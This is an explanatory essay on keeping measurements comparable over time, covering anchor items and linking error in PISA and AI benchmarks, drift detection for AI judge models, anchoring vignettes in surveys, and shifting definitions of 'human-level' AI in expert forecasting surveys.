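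Some analysts don't assume that any anchor is perfectly stable. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, compared how AI models responded to the same harmful requests in ten languages. As anchors, they used the 40 requests whose difficulty in other languages differed least from their difficulty in English. Because this selection was only a rule of thumb, they let each anchor's difficulty vary slightly between languages, as in the Bayesian approach to measurement invariance. This limits the error from a few poorly chosen anchors, but the selection still assumes that the typical item's difficulty does not differ much between languages.

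### Linking error in PISA

The best-known series that depends on anchors is the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), the OECD's test of 15-year-olds around the world. The OECD reported in September 2026 that average scores across its mostly wealthy member countries had fallen by 22 points in mathematics and 28 points in reading between 2015 and 2025. The scale originally had a standard deviation of 100 points.

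A different selection of anchors would have given a slightly different trend. Robitzsch and Lüdtke describe *linking error* as the variability in a trend due to the choice of items. A simple estimate is the standard deviation of the anchors' differences divided by the square root of the number of anchors. In the five-anchor example, this is 0.45/√5, or about 0.2, so the analyst would report a shift of 0.4 with a standard error of 0.2. The drifted item biases the estimated shift and also increases its standard error. PISA uses a more elaborate method, which changed in 2015.

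Testing more pupils does not reduce linking error, as the Danish research centre VIVE points out in its account of PISA 2025. VIVE puts the standard error at 1 to 3 points for most countries' averages and about 0.4 for the OECD average. If the linking error between two rounds were 4 points (an invented figure), a country whose average has a standard error of 2.4 points in each round would need a change of about 10 points for statistical significance at the 5% level. The OECD average would still need a change of about 8 points, because nearly all of its uncertainty would come from the link. The reported falls in reading and mathematics are well above 8 points, but a change of 5 points would not be significant.

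The Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025* explains that linking error reflects changes between rounds in the test's content, frameworks or delivery. In 2015 PISA made computers its main form of testing and adopted a more flexible statistical model. It also began treating unanswered questions at the end of the test as if the pupil had never received them, rather than as wrong. The OECD allowed for these changes in its linking error instead of recalculating the earlier results by the new methods. A wider margin of error is reasonable when a change could either raise or lower scores. It is less satisfactory for the rule on unanswered questions, which probably favours countries where many pupils run out of time.

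Linking error also misses any drift that the anchors share. If every anchor became harder by the same amount, their changes in difficulty would have no spread, and the simple formula would give a linking error of zero. The same problem arises when every intercept in a factor model shifts together. The OECD notes that reading scores fell while pupils spent more time on screens and read less for enjoyment. If pupils have become less used to sustained reading, most of the older reading questions may have become harder together. That would be a real decline if reading ability includes sustained reading, but the linking error would be the same whether or not it does.

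### Item banks that change all the time

Some tests no longer have distinct versions. The Duolingo English Test, for example, draws on a growing bank of questions, many written by AI. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues, 2026) describes how to keep such a bank on one scale. The usual approach is to refit a single model to every answer ever collected, which gets slower with each update and can exceed a computer's memory.

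They instead analyse each quarter separately. Tens of thousands of items and hundreds of thousands of test-takers appear in each quarter, and items that appear in more than one quarter can serve as anchors. The procedure has four main steps:

1. Estimate the item difficulties for the quarter on its own scale.
2. Calculate a provisional mean-sigma link to a reference quarter, remove the tenth of the anchors that fit it worst, and recalculate, up to five times.
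3. Link the quarter to the reference by matching the curves of the remaining anchors. Anchors with more answers count for more, and the calculation limits the influence of those that still disagree with the rest.
4. Repeat the link for 200 plausible sets of item parameters, so that uncertainty about the link carries over into the final estimates.

The analysts then combine the quarters' estimates for each item. This method assumes only that the anchors are stable in aggregate, whereas using each quarter's estimates as the starting point for the next would require assuming that every reused item was stable. Linking each quarter directly to the same reference also prevents errors from accumulating over a long chain of links.

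Jewsbury and colleagues tested the method on four quarters of data, few enough to analyse together as well. The item locations (difficulties) from the two analyses had a correlation of 0.998. This is good evidence that the method reproduces the results of analysing all the data together, but not that the items were stable. If most of the bank had become easier because test-takers were sharing questions online, the change would probably have appeared in both analyses as an improvement in English.

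In tests of AI systems, researchers can also keep the test-takers unchanged. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, used nine AI models to measure the difficulties of a bank of anchor items. They hold those difficulties fixed when they test a new model. If the new model is too strong or too weak for the bank, they write items closer to its level and give these to the original nine models, which places the new items on the same scale. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, divided large benchmarks into subsets, estimated item difficulties separately for each, and linked the subsets by the mean-sigma method. They needed no common items because every model had answered every question.

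A model whose developer has left it unchanged should perform equally well on the same question a year later, apart from random variation, so a change in its results can reveal a change in how the question is scored. Pupils can't be used for this check because they learn and forget between tests. The check only works while the old models remain available, and it reveals little about questions that none of them can answer.

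### Reusing anchors and keeping them secret

An anchor has to appear in at least two versions, and each appearance gives pupils, teachers and coaching companies another chance to learn the answer. Once a question leaks, pupils of the same ability find it easier, as with the fifth anchor in the example, and an analyst who keeps it will overstate pupils' progress. Leaks almost always make questions easier, so their effects are unlikely to cancel out. The median protects the series only while most anchors remain secret.

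Testing agencies often publish some questions as samples, keep the anchors confidential and replace a few anchors in each round. Frequently replacing anchors limits leaks, but distant versions then have no anchors in common. They have to be linked through the versions in between, and errors build up with each link. Keeping some anchors for the whole series links distant versions directly, but those questions are the most likely to leak.

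Adaptive tests, which choose each question based on the answers so far, can reduce the risk of overexposing particular questions by drawing on more of the question bank. In Li and colleagues' test, the program picks at random from the five most informative questions instead of always asking the best one. Questions in AI tests can also leak without being published, because an evaluator who tests a model on its developer's servers has to send the developer the questions. They may then end up in a later model's training data.

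Keeping questions secret also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the concept has changed. Parents and teachers who want to know what a 28-point fall in reading scores means can look at the sample questions, but not at most of the questions that connect the two years. They have to trust the agency that those questions still measure what people mean by reading.

### Old anchors and new content

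A more fundamental objection is that anchors must come from an earlier version, so they represent the old concept. According to the *PISA 2025 national report for England*, for example, PISA's 2025 science framework is broader than the one from 2015, when science was last the main subject. It adds a competency in researching and evaluating scientific information and using it to make decisions, which includes judging whether a source is credible. It also adds three competencies in environmental science, one of which is to "demonstrate hope and respect for diverse perspectives" in solving environmental crises. PISA still reports science scores on a scale meant to be comparable with earlier rounds.

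Suppose none of the anchors tests how well pupils judge sources, and results on the anchors show that pupils' average ability has stayed at 0. The analyst then estimates the difficulty of a new question about sources. If 30% of pupils of average ability answer it correctly, the Rasch model gives it a difficulty of 0.85. If 60% do, its difficulty is −0.41. The average score is 0 in both cases, because the model counts any weakness at judging sources as part of the question's difficulty. New content therefore has almost no effect on the measured trend when it first appears, however well or badly pupils do on it.

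Once the new questions appear in a second round, they can also serve as anchors, and any later progress in judging sources will affect the scores. NAEP's analysts recommended a waiting period for new items after the reading anomaly, and this is another reason to have one. But later rounds can't show how well the pupils of 2015 would have judged sources.

Test designers usually want the anchor items to have the same mix of topics and difficulties as the whole test. When the concept changes, the anchors can match the old mix or the new one, but not both. The agency can check whether pupils who do well on the old content also do well on the new. If they do, a single scale is defensible, although the two abilities could still change at different rates later. If they don't, it would be clearer to continue the trend for the old content and start a separate one for the new.

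### Anchors that reveal a changed scorer

Anchors can also show whether the scorer has changed. Many companies use one AI model, called a judge, to grade the answers of another. If the average grade falls, the answers may have become worse, or the judge's supplier may have updated it without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) distinguishes these causes with a fixed set of answers that people have already graded.

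The current judge re-scores these anchors while it grades the product's new answers. In Li's main set-up, the judge re-scores one of 200 anchors, chosen at random, after every five new answers. The monitor tracks the gap between the judge's score and the human grade on the anchors. The set of anchor answers and their human grades never changes, so apart from chance, only a change in the judge can shift the gap. If the product deteriorates, its new answers will score lower, but the gap will not be affected.

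A second monitor tracks the scores of the product's new answers. Because the same judge gives those scores, a stricter judge can set off this alarm too. Li therefore attributes the change to the judge if the anchor alarm comes first or follows the product alarm within a set number of answers. Otherwise, Li attributes a product alarm to a change in the product.

Li tested the method with grades of AI-written answers on five qualities, such as helpfulness. Each simulated run had 1,200 new answers, and the change came after the first 300. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs, and in 50 of 60 runs with a second dataset of text summaries. All the runs simulated the same version change. The method never attributed the change to the product, but the test made that error unlikely, because the new judge was mostly more lenient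 and the product monitor reacts only to falling scores.

In a second, more demanding experiment, Li kept the same judge but told it to grade more strictly, which lowered most of its scores and made the product look worse. With a waiting period of 300 answers, the method correctly identified a change in the judge in 110 of 120 runs. The product had also deteriorated in half of the runs, but Li still counted "judge" as the correct verdict because a changed judge makes the evidence about the product unreliable. With a waiting period of 50 answers, the method was correct in 91 runs. On the summaries, where the stricter instructions lowered scores more, it was correct in every run with the longer wait.

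The number of anchors also matters. Li artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors, the method correctly attributed the drop to the judge in all 60 runs, even with the short waiting period. With 50 anchors, which the judge re-scored a quarter as often, it wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 48 of the 60 runs, because the product alarm went off long before the anchors provided enough evidence.

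Li also tried what he calls the standard industry practice, a rolling test that compares recent anchor scores with the original ones each time a new score arrives. It raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed, and in 67% with the summaries. Each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so 27 independent checks would raise the overall chance to 75%. The rolling test makes far more checks than that, but they overlap and so are not independent.

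Li's own monitor avoids this by working like a series of bets at fair odds that the judge has changed. A gambler who starts with one unit and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 100 chance of reaching 100 units, however long the betting continues. Li runs ten such series, one for higher scores and one for lower scores on each of the five qualities, and raises the alarm when any of them reaches 100. The overall chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 10%, and in the simulations it was about 3%.

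The method still depends on the human grades remaining a valid standard. Suppose a company used to value detailed answers and now prefers brief ones. A judge that follows the new policy will disagree with the old grades, and the monitor will flag the judge as having drifted, even though the grades are out of date. Li recommends that people regrade the anchors periodically. If similar graders regrade the same answers, the difference between the old and new grades also measures how far the human standard has moved.

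## Using described cases to find out what respondents mean by a category

When people rate themselves, each respondent is also the scorer. Researchers can check an AI judge by having it re-score the same answers, and they can check survey respondents similarly by having them rate the same short descriptions of imaginary people. If a respondent rates a description higher than she did two years ago, the difference can't come from a change in the person described. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) proposed these descriptions, called *anchoring vignettes*, in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*.

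They wanted to compare countries rather than years. One of their examples comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who pointed out that Kerala has the longest life expectancy of any Indian state and also the highest rate of self-reported illness. Americans report the same illnesses at even higher rates. People with good medical care probably learn to count more things as illness, so a health ministry that relied on self-reports would send its doctors to the wrong places.

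### Political influence in China and Mexico

King and colleagues asked people how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, offering five answers, from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". They then asked the same question about five imaginary people who all lacked clean drinking water. Alison, who has the most influence, supports an opposition candidate who has promised to deal with the problem and is about to win. Jane could vote for the opposition but thinks it would be pointless, because the government is certain to win. Moses can't vote, believes nobody in the government cares, and suffers in silence.

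The pilot surveys, in 2002, covered 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones. The Chinese respondents reported having more say than the Mexicans did, although Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party in a free election and Chinese voters had no such opportunity. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own influence below that of Moses, a character in the vignettes, so they seem to have needed much less influence than the Mexicans before they would call it "a little say".

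After adjustment for age, sex and education, the Chinese respondents were 0.67 units above the Mexicans on the raw answers, but 0.36 units below them when the vignettes were used to correct the answers. One unit is the standard deviation among people with the same characteristics. The new order agrees with what is known about the two political systems, but there was no independent measure of influence to check the size of the correction against.

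### What the method assumes

The correction depends on two assumptions. *Response consistency* means that people rate themselves and the vignettes by the same standard. It fails if, for example, a respondent who feels inferior to the people described would need more influence than they do to count as having "a lot of say". *Vignette equivalence* means that everyone understands a vignette as describing the same level, apart from random error.

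The second assumption can fail in ways that are hard to foresee. King and colleagues considered describing a very healthy person as someone who can run 20 kilometres. In some of their test interviews in sub-Saharan Africa, people thought that anyone who would consider running that far must be peculiar, if not mentally ill, and therefore less healthy than someone who could run only five kilometres.

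In a repeated survey, both assumptions must also hold over time. Respondents can change their standards between waves if they apply the new standards to both themselves and the vignettes, but each vignette must still describe the same level as before.

### Correcting a rating by hand

The simplest correction replaces each respondent's rating with her position relative to the vignettes. With two vignettes there are five positions: below both (1), level with the lower (2), between them (3), level with the higher (4) and above both (5). Each further vignette adds two more. Suppose a respondent gives these ratings in two waves:

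| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Her own influence | 3 | 4 |
| Lower vignette | 2 | 4 |
| Higher vignette | 4 | 5 |
| Corrected position | 3 | 2 |

Her rating of herself rose by a point, but her corrected position fell from above the lower vignette in the first wave to level with it in the second. She now rates everyone more generously, which is recalibration, and her position has fallen relative to the two people in the vignettes, who stayed the same. Unlike the then-test, this method does not require her to remember anything.

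The positions are only an order, so they do not show how far she fell. If the ratings were continuous and free of error, a researcher could set the lower vignette at 0 and the higher at 1 and calculate

level = (own rating − lower vignette) / (higher vignette − lower vignette)

Her level would be (3 − 2)/(4 − 2) = 0.5 in the first wave and (4 − 4)/(5 − 4) = 0 in the second.

Real answers often don't give a single position. If she had rated herself and both vignettes 4, her position could be anything from 2 to 4. King and colleagues also treat vignettes rated in the wrong order as ties, so the method loses information whenever respondents fail to tell the vignettes apart.

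Their statistical model loses less information. It assumes that each person perceives her own level with some random error, then chooses an answer by comparing that perception with a set of thresholds, one between each pair of neighbouring categories. The thresholds can vary with characteristics such as age, education and country. For instance, people might call someone "elderly" from age 40 where lives are short and from 65 where they are long. The answers about the vignettes show where each kind of respondent puts the thresholds, and the model uses these to interpret the self-ratings.

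Because the model estimates thresholds for kinds of people, only some respondents need to rate the vignettes. King and colleagues suggest that a repeated survey could leave the vignettes out of some waves. That would save money, but it assumes that standards in those waves can be inferred from the other waves, so a researcher who suspects that standards are changing needs the vignettes in every wave.

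### Checks against objective measures

King and colleagues tested the method on eyesight, which an eye chart can measure independently. The chart showed that Chinese respondents had considerably worse vision than Slovakian ones, but in the survey both groups reported about the same difficulty recognising someone across a road. After the correction, the Chinese respondents' estimated vision was 0.46 units worse, again on a scale with a standard deviation of 1. This is good evidence that the vignettes moved the comparison in the right direction, though the chart can't confirm the size of the difference because it uses a different scale.

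*Validating the Use of Vignettes for Subjective Threshold Scales* (Van Soest, Delaney and colleagues, 2007) tested response consistency more directly, using a survey of students in Dublin. The students reported how many drinks they had on a typical drinking day and rated their own drinking from "mild" to "extreme". They also rated the drinking of an imaginary John or Mary, who had a stated number of drinks on a night out. Among all students, 38.7% rated seven to ten drinks as excessive or extreme for John or Mary. Among students who usually had seven to nine drinks themselves, 19.2% did so, and 19.6% gave their own drinking one of those ratings. These heavier drinkers were more lenient than students overall, but about equally lenient towards themselves and towards John or Mary.

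Correcting for these differences in standards raised the estimated correlation between self-rated drinking and the number of drinks from 0.64 to 0.73. A formal test still rejected the strictest version of the model, in which response consistency holds and both measures reflect exactly the same underlying quantity. Van Soest and colleagues attributed the rejection more to the second condition than to the first, because the number of drinks on a typical occasion does not reflect how often people drink. Under a standard criterion that rewards fit and penalises complexity, the preferred model kept response consistency and dropped the second condition.

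The results for older people in England were less favourable. *Slipping Anchor?* (Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues, 2009) tested response consistency for vignettes about mobility and cognitive functioning. It used objective indicators of health to estimate people's standards a second way. For both mobility and cognition, these estimates differed from the standards implied by the vignettes. However, a weaker test, with less demanding assumptions, did not reject response consistency for cognition.

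They also tested vignette equivalence by checking whether different kinds of people perceive the same gap between any two vignettes. The perceived gaps differed for both mobility and cognition. Matching gaps would have proved little anyway, because the test can't detect a shift that affects all the vignettes equally. If women saw every described person as one unit more disabled than men did, the gaps between the vignettes would be the same for both. Drift in anchor items and intercepts can go undetected for the same reason.

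Drinking may be an easier subject because a vignette can state the number of drinks exactly, whereas a few sentences about someone's mobility leave the reader to imagine the rest. Van Soest and colleagues themselves expected vignettes to work less well where the objective situation is more ambiguous. *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research* (Grol-Prokopczyk, Verdes-Tennant and colleagues, 2015) adds that many vignettes already in use have never been formally evaluated in this way.

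### Work disability in two waves

Most vignette studies compare groups in a single year. *Dynamics of work disability reporting in Europe* (Angelini, Cavapozzi and Paccagnella, 2009) used vignettes to compare the same people over time. Its 796 respondents, from six European countries, were mostly in their fifties and early sixties. In 2004 and again in 2006, each said how far health problems limited the work they could do and rated the same vignettes. In the vignettes, Kevin has a stiff back that low doses of medication relieve, Anthony gets depressed for a day or two every three weeks, and Eve has had heart problems and sometimes feels chest pain under stress.

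If disability means at least a moderate limitation, the overall rate fell only from 18.0% to 17.7%. But 7.5% of respondents had become disabled and 7.8% had stopped being disabled, which is a surprising number of recoveries in two years at that age. Angelini and colleagues concluded that many of those who seemed to recover had the same health problem as before but had come to regard it as less limiting. When they used a model to hold everyone to the standards of 2004, the share who recovered fell to 2.1%, and the share who became disabled rose to 17.5%.

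These figures probably overstate the effect. A simulation using 2004 standards should reproduce the 18.0% disability rate that people reported in 2004, but this one gives 9.8%. Recoveries therefore fell partly because the simulation began with fewer disabled people. As a share of those disabled in 2004, recoveries still fell a lot, from 43% to 22%.

The model also estimated each vignette's severity separately for each wave. It rated all three as 0.7 to 0.9 units more severe in 2006, even though the descriptions had not changed, but these estimates are imprecise. If the model had held severity constant, as vignette equivalence over time requires, it would have attributed less of the change to new standards.

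The unadjusted vignette ratings are easier to interpret. The share of respondents who considered Kevin at least moderately limited fell from 62% to 50%, and the share for Eve fell from 79% to 73%. For Anthony it rose slightly, from 38% to 39%. Respondents had apparently become less likely to count back pain, and perhaps heart trouble, as limiting. If their standard had changed for all conditions, the share for Anthony should have fallen too.

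Individuals were much less consistent than these averages suggest. In Kevin's case, 42% of respondents changed their minds, in one direction or the other, about whether he was at least moderately limited. Topp, Heesen and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, found the same instability among patients with multiple sclerosis or psoriasis. In their study, 100 patients rated 16 vignettes about quality of life, and 93 of the patients rated them again three to six months later. Agreement between the two rounds was no higher than 0.55 for any vignette, where 1 is perfect agreement. Yet the average rating changed significantly for only three of the 16, because most individual changes cancelled out.

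The patients had also explained their ratings aloud, but three researchers who compared the explanations couldn't agree on what counted as a change of reasoning. A patient might mention one detail of a vignette in the first interview and another in the second, for no apparent reason. Topp and colleagues concluded that vignettes might not be suitable for detecting response shift.

Random changes of mind make one person's corrected position unreliable, so the respondent who fell from position 3 to position 2 may not have lost any influence. The results are less discouraging for a survey that reports only averages, since most of this noise cancels out in a large sample. But the study can't show that vignettes would have detected a real shift in standards, because nobody knows whether one occurred.

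### A proposal for surveys of AI experts

Surveys that ask AI experts about human-level machines usually give a definition, but experts still have to decide what would satisfy it. Vignettes could show where they draw the line. As a proposal, a survey could ask in every wave whether each of these imaginary systems is human-level:

1. System A scores higher than the average successful candidate on the written examinations that lawyers, doctors and accountants took in 2025. It can't complete a task that would take a person more than an hour unless someone corrects its work along the way.
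2. System B can do everything System A can. It can also do the whole job of an average accountant or software developer of 2025 for a month without help, as long as all the work is on a computer.
3. System C can do everything System B can. It can also control a robot that cooks, cleans and repairs plumbing in unfamiliar homes as well as the average person paid to do so in 2025.
4. System D can do every task, mental or physical, at least as well as the best human specialist of 2025.

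The survey would tell experts to assume that each system costs less to run than a human worker, so that only ability varies. Since each system can do everything the one before it can, an expert who accepts System B as a member of the category should also accept C and D. We can then tell from her answers whether she draws the line for the category before A, between two neighbouring systems, or beyond D.

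Researchers could use these lines to interpret forecasts. Suppose that in the first wave, half the experts accept System B and expect human-level AI in 2035 on average, while the other half accept only C and D and expect it in 2045. The overall average is 2040. By the second wave, the experts who accept B expect it in 2032 and the stricter ones in 2042, but 80% of experts are now in the stricter group. The overall average is still 2040, even though both groups now expect human-level AI, as they define it, three years sooner.

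One weakness of comparing within groups is that the experts who became stricter between waves may differ from those who were always strict. Interviewing the same experts each time would help. The survey could also ask when each of the four systems will exist, so that the forecasts don't depend on the term "human-level".

However, the descriptions could also change meaning, and System A's is the most likely to. Before language models could pass professional examinations, many readers would have assumed that a machine that passed them could also do much of a lawyer's work. Experts who have since seen models pass examinations but fail at parts of the job will assume less. They would imagine a weaker system from the same description, just as the people who heard about the 20-kilometre runner imagined a less healthy man than the researchers intended.

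An expert who starts her career in 2040 will not remember what an accountant did in 2025, and even today it's unclear whether the accountant in System B's description has AI tools. The organisers should specify that the accountant has none, and keep an archive of real tasks from 2025, with examples of average work, for experts to consult. The robot's chores in System C are more likely to remain familiar. System D's description needs the least interpretation, but nearly every expert would call the system human-level, and a vignette reveals little about standards unless respondents disagree about it. System D would mainly help to identify careless answers.

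If experts came to read less into all the descriptions, fewer would accept each system, and their definition would wrongly appear to have become stricter. To check for this, the organisers could ask what else each system can do, such as whether System B could run a small online shop for a month or notice that a client was lying. If fewer experts said yes in a later wave, they would be reading less into the description, even if their idea of "human-level" had stayed the same. The organisers could then add the missing detail and give the old and new descriptions to random halves of the sample for at least one wave.

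## "Human-level" in repeated surveys of AI experts

Organisers of AI expert surveys have relied on written definitions of "human-level", not vignettes. The definitions differ a good deal, and forecasts of when there will be a 50% chance of such machines range from 2040 to the twenty-second century.

### What a definition has to settle

A definition has to specify what the machines must do, since doing every task is a different requirement from doing most occupations. It also has to specify which people the machines must match, in what year those people work, and whether those people have AI tools. It needs a limit on cost, because a machine that does an hour of bookkeeping for $10,000 will not replace a bookkeeper. Someone also has to judge whether a machine has met the standard.

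Forecasts of human-level AI can differ by many years depending on which human ability is the benchmark. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a survey of 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The participants gave machines a 50% chance of reaching each of three milestones that could count as human-level: passing a nine-year-old's school exams by 2030, passing the Turing test by 2040 and doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045.

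In their 2012 and 2013 survey, Müller and Bostrom avoided the phrase "human-level" because they found it elusive and thought it would put some experts off. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine able to do most professions "at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have explained "most", which could mean most professions or the professions of most workers. If half of all workers drive, sell or clean, a machine could master hundreds of specialised professions without being able to do the work of most people.

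Later organisers settled only some of these points. The table includes a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly.

| Survey | What machines must do | Whom they must match or beat | Year of the human standard | Cost | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions | A typical human | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
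| Expert Survey on Progress in AI, 2016 onwards | Every task or, in another version, every occupation | Human workers | Not stated | Less than human workers | Not stated |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks | The median person paid to do the task | 2019 | Not stated | Not stated |
| LEAP, 2026 | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | A professional at the 90th percentile | 2025 | At most five times human labour | A majority of panelists |

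None of these definitions makes clear whether the people may use AI tools. The definitions also have no obvious order of difficulty. LEAP's definition leaves out plumbing and surgery, which makes it easier to satisfy than "every task", but it requires the machine to beat a professional who is better than 90% of her colleagues. "Human workers" could mean average workers or the best ones.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first wave of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Grace and her colleagues considered their definition more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's, so they expected the earlier survey to give earlier dates, which it did. The median expert in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a 50% chance by 2040, while Grace and her colleagues' combined forecast reached 50% in 2061.

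But the difference may have little to do with the definition. Toby Walsh used Müller and Bostrom's definition to survey other experts for *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). The median dates were 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists, slightly later than the median of 2057 among the experts Grace and colleagues surveyed, even though Müller and Bostrom's standard was supposedly easier to meet. The largest group in Müller and Bostrom's own sample, 72 of 170, came from AGI conferences and had a median of 2040, ten years earlier than the median for a group drawn from the most-cited authors in AI. The choice of respondents seems to have mattered more than the definition. Many experts may also have been answering about a general idea of human-level AI rather than the exact definition.

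### Identical words in 2016, 2022 and 2023

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is the clearest case of fixed wording in this field. In its first three waves, respondents put a 50% chance on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2061, 2060 and 2047 respectively. The organisers ask some respondents for the probability that machines will reach a milestone within 10, 20 and 50 years, but an early version of the HLMI question mistakenly had 40 years instead of 50, and they kept even that in later waves.

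AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists changes to the order of the questions, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions minor edits to keep the descriptions of individual tasks accurate. For example, respondents in 2016 read that certain Atari games "have posed problems" for a particular type of AI system, and this wording later became "initially posed problems". But the 2023 survey still included a note that image classifiers "currently" often need hundreds of examples, still citing the same 2015 paper. Leaving such a note alone may mislead respondents about the state of the field, while correcting it changes what they are responding to.

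The switch from two publication venues to six probably had little effect on the HLMI forecast. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023, the 50% dates given by authors from the two original venues and those from the four new ones were about three months apart. The two groups differed by about six years on a separate question about automating all occupations, but this is small compared with the 48 years by which that forecast moved between 2022 and 2023.

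AI Impacts, the research group that runs the survey, carried out a fourth wave in 2024. The group promised in its FAQ to release the results soon, but they do not appear to be public as of early December 2026. The published series therefore ends in October 2023.

That leaves the 13-year move between 2022 and 2023, when two phrases may have changed meaning. If respondents began to picture "human workers" as people who use ChatGPT, machines would have to beat stronger competitors, and the forecast should have moved later. It moved earlier, so under this interpretation opinion changed by more than 13 years. "Every task" may have had the opposite effect. After a year of news about chatbots, experts may have thought mainly of computer work, which machines could master sooner than manual work such as plumbing.

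Questions about particular occupations leave less room for interpretation. Grace and colleagues compared the 2022 and 2023 answers of people asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could fully automate an occupation, leaving out the most extreme answers. The average fell by about 22 years for AI researchers, six for surgeons and three and a half for retail salespeople, but hardly changed for truck drivers. This pattern looks like a response to real progress in language and programming. A looser reading of "every task" would not have changed the forecast for AI researchers.

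Experts may also have been correcting forecasts that were too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared more recent forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that AI experts had expected slower progress. Although this evidence comes from a later period, it shows that experts can have good reason to bring their dates forward even when their understanding of the question hasn't changed.

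### Two questions about nearly the same event

In each wave, the organisers asked a random subset of respondents about the "full automation of labour" instead of HLMI. They defined this as the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023, the 50% date for full automation was 2116, 69 years later than for HLMI, even though occupations consist of tasks and machines that can do every task should therefore be able to do every occupation.

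The context of the questions may explain part of the gap. Before respondents forecast full automation, they forecast the automation of four specific occupations and named one they expected to be among the last to be automated. This may have made them think about difficult cases. Only the HLMI question told them to assume that scientific work would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also think that an occupation involves more than its separate tasks, such as taking responsibility when something goes wrong.

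The gap between the two dates grew between 2016 and 2022, so the two questions give different trends. The HLMI date moved a year earlier, while the date for full automation moved more than 25 years later, to 2164. Depending on the question, a reader could conclude that experts' expectations had barely changed or that experts had become much more cautious. Small samples may explain some of the difference, since only 97 people answered the question about full automation in 2016 and 202 in 2022.

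AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining answers to the question about tasks with answers to the question about occupations. This is reasonable if the two questions are imperfect ways of asking about one event, but if respondents think of them as different events, the combined date describes neither.

The question format also affects the forecasts. Half of the respondents receive *fixed probabilities* and say how many years it will take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The others receive *fixed years* and say how likely the event is within each period. In 2023, the time to a 50% chance of HLMI was 17 years with fixed probabilities and 34 years with fixed years, although the definition was the same.

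This difference need not distort the trend, because the organisers assign half the sample to each version every time. With equal halves, the average of 17 and 34 years is 25.5. If three-quarters of the sample had received the fixed-years version, the average would have been about 30 years, and the forecast would have seemed to move more than four years later even if no one had changed their opinion. The trend is more reliable than the date, which depends heavily on the form of the question.

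Even fixed wording refers to different years in different waves. "Within ten years" meant by 2026 in the first survey and by 2033 in the third. This matters if people think in convenient intervals rather than dates. Müller and Bostrom note that predictions about AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when they are made. Respondents who always answered "25 years" would move the predicted date one year later every year. Reporting both the interval and the date makes such a habit easier to spot. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports both: the wait for HLMI was about eight years shorter in 2022 than in 2016, although the date had hardly moved.

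### Why most task forecasts moved later

The survey also asks when AI will be able to do specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a school history essay. Grace and colleagues compared the forecasts for 18 of these tasks with those from 2016 and found that 15 had moved later, even though AI had made a lot of progress. The 18 appear to be the tasks, out of 32 in the survey, that the 2017 paper showed in a chart.

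One possible explanation is that experts had come to read the tasks more strictly. In 2016, a respondent might have thought a machine could "provide phone banking services as well as human operators" if it understood callers and followed the bank's procedures. By 2023, she might have seen chatbots invent facts and added the requirement that the machine not do so. That would make the task harder even though its wording was the same.

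However, part of the pattern follows from arithmetic. In 2016, the median forecasts were 3 years for playing the video game Angry Birds better than any human, 3.6 for winning the World Series of Poker, 5.6 for folding laundry and 6 for beating the best players of the video game StarCraft 2. All four dates had passed by October 2023. The organisers kept every task in the survey whether or not they thought AI could already do it, and the answers could only refer to the future. These four forecasts therefore had to move later, however much progress AI had made.

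If each of the 18 forecasts had been equally likely to move in either direction, at least 15 would have moved later about 0.4% of the time. Four of them had to move later. Of the other 14, 11 moved later, and at least that many would do so about 3% of the time under the same assumption. Even the 3% figure overstates the evidence, because the forecasts are not independent. Each task also had only 24 to 52 answers in 2016, compared with around 250 in 2023.

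Some of the original forecasts were probably too optimistic. Anyone who expected laundry-folding robots by 2022 and had not seen a good one by 2023 should then have chosen a later date. Several of the tasks involve robots, and forecasts for those could move later for this reason even if progress elsewhere was rapid.

Between 2022 and 2023, when experts first had wide experience of chatbots' failings, 21 of the 32 dates moved earlier, and the average shift across all the tasks was one year earlier. If stricter readings were the main cause of the pattern, the dates should have moved later in this period too. This does not rule out stricter readings, because real progress could have outweighed their effect. But the passed dates and the early optimism seem to explain most of the pattern.

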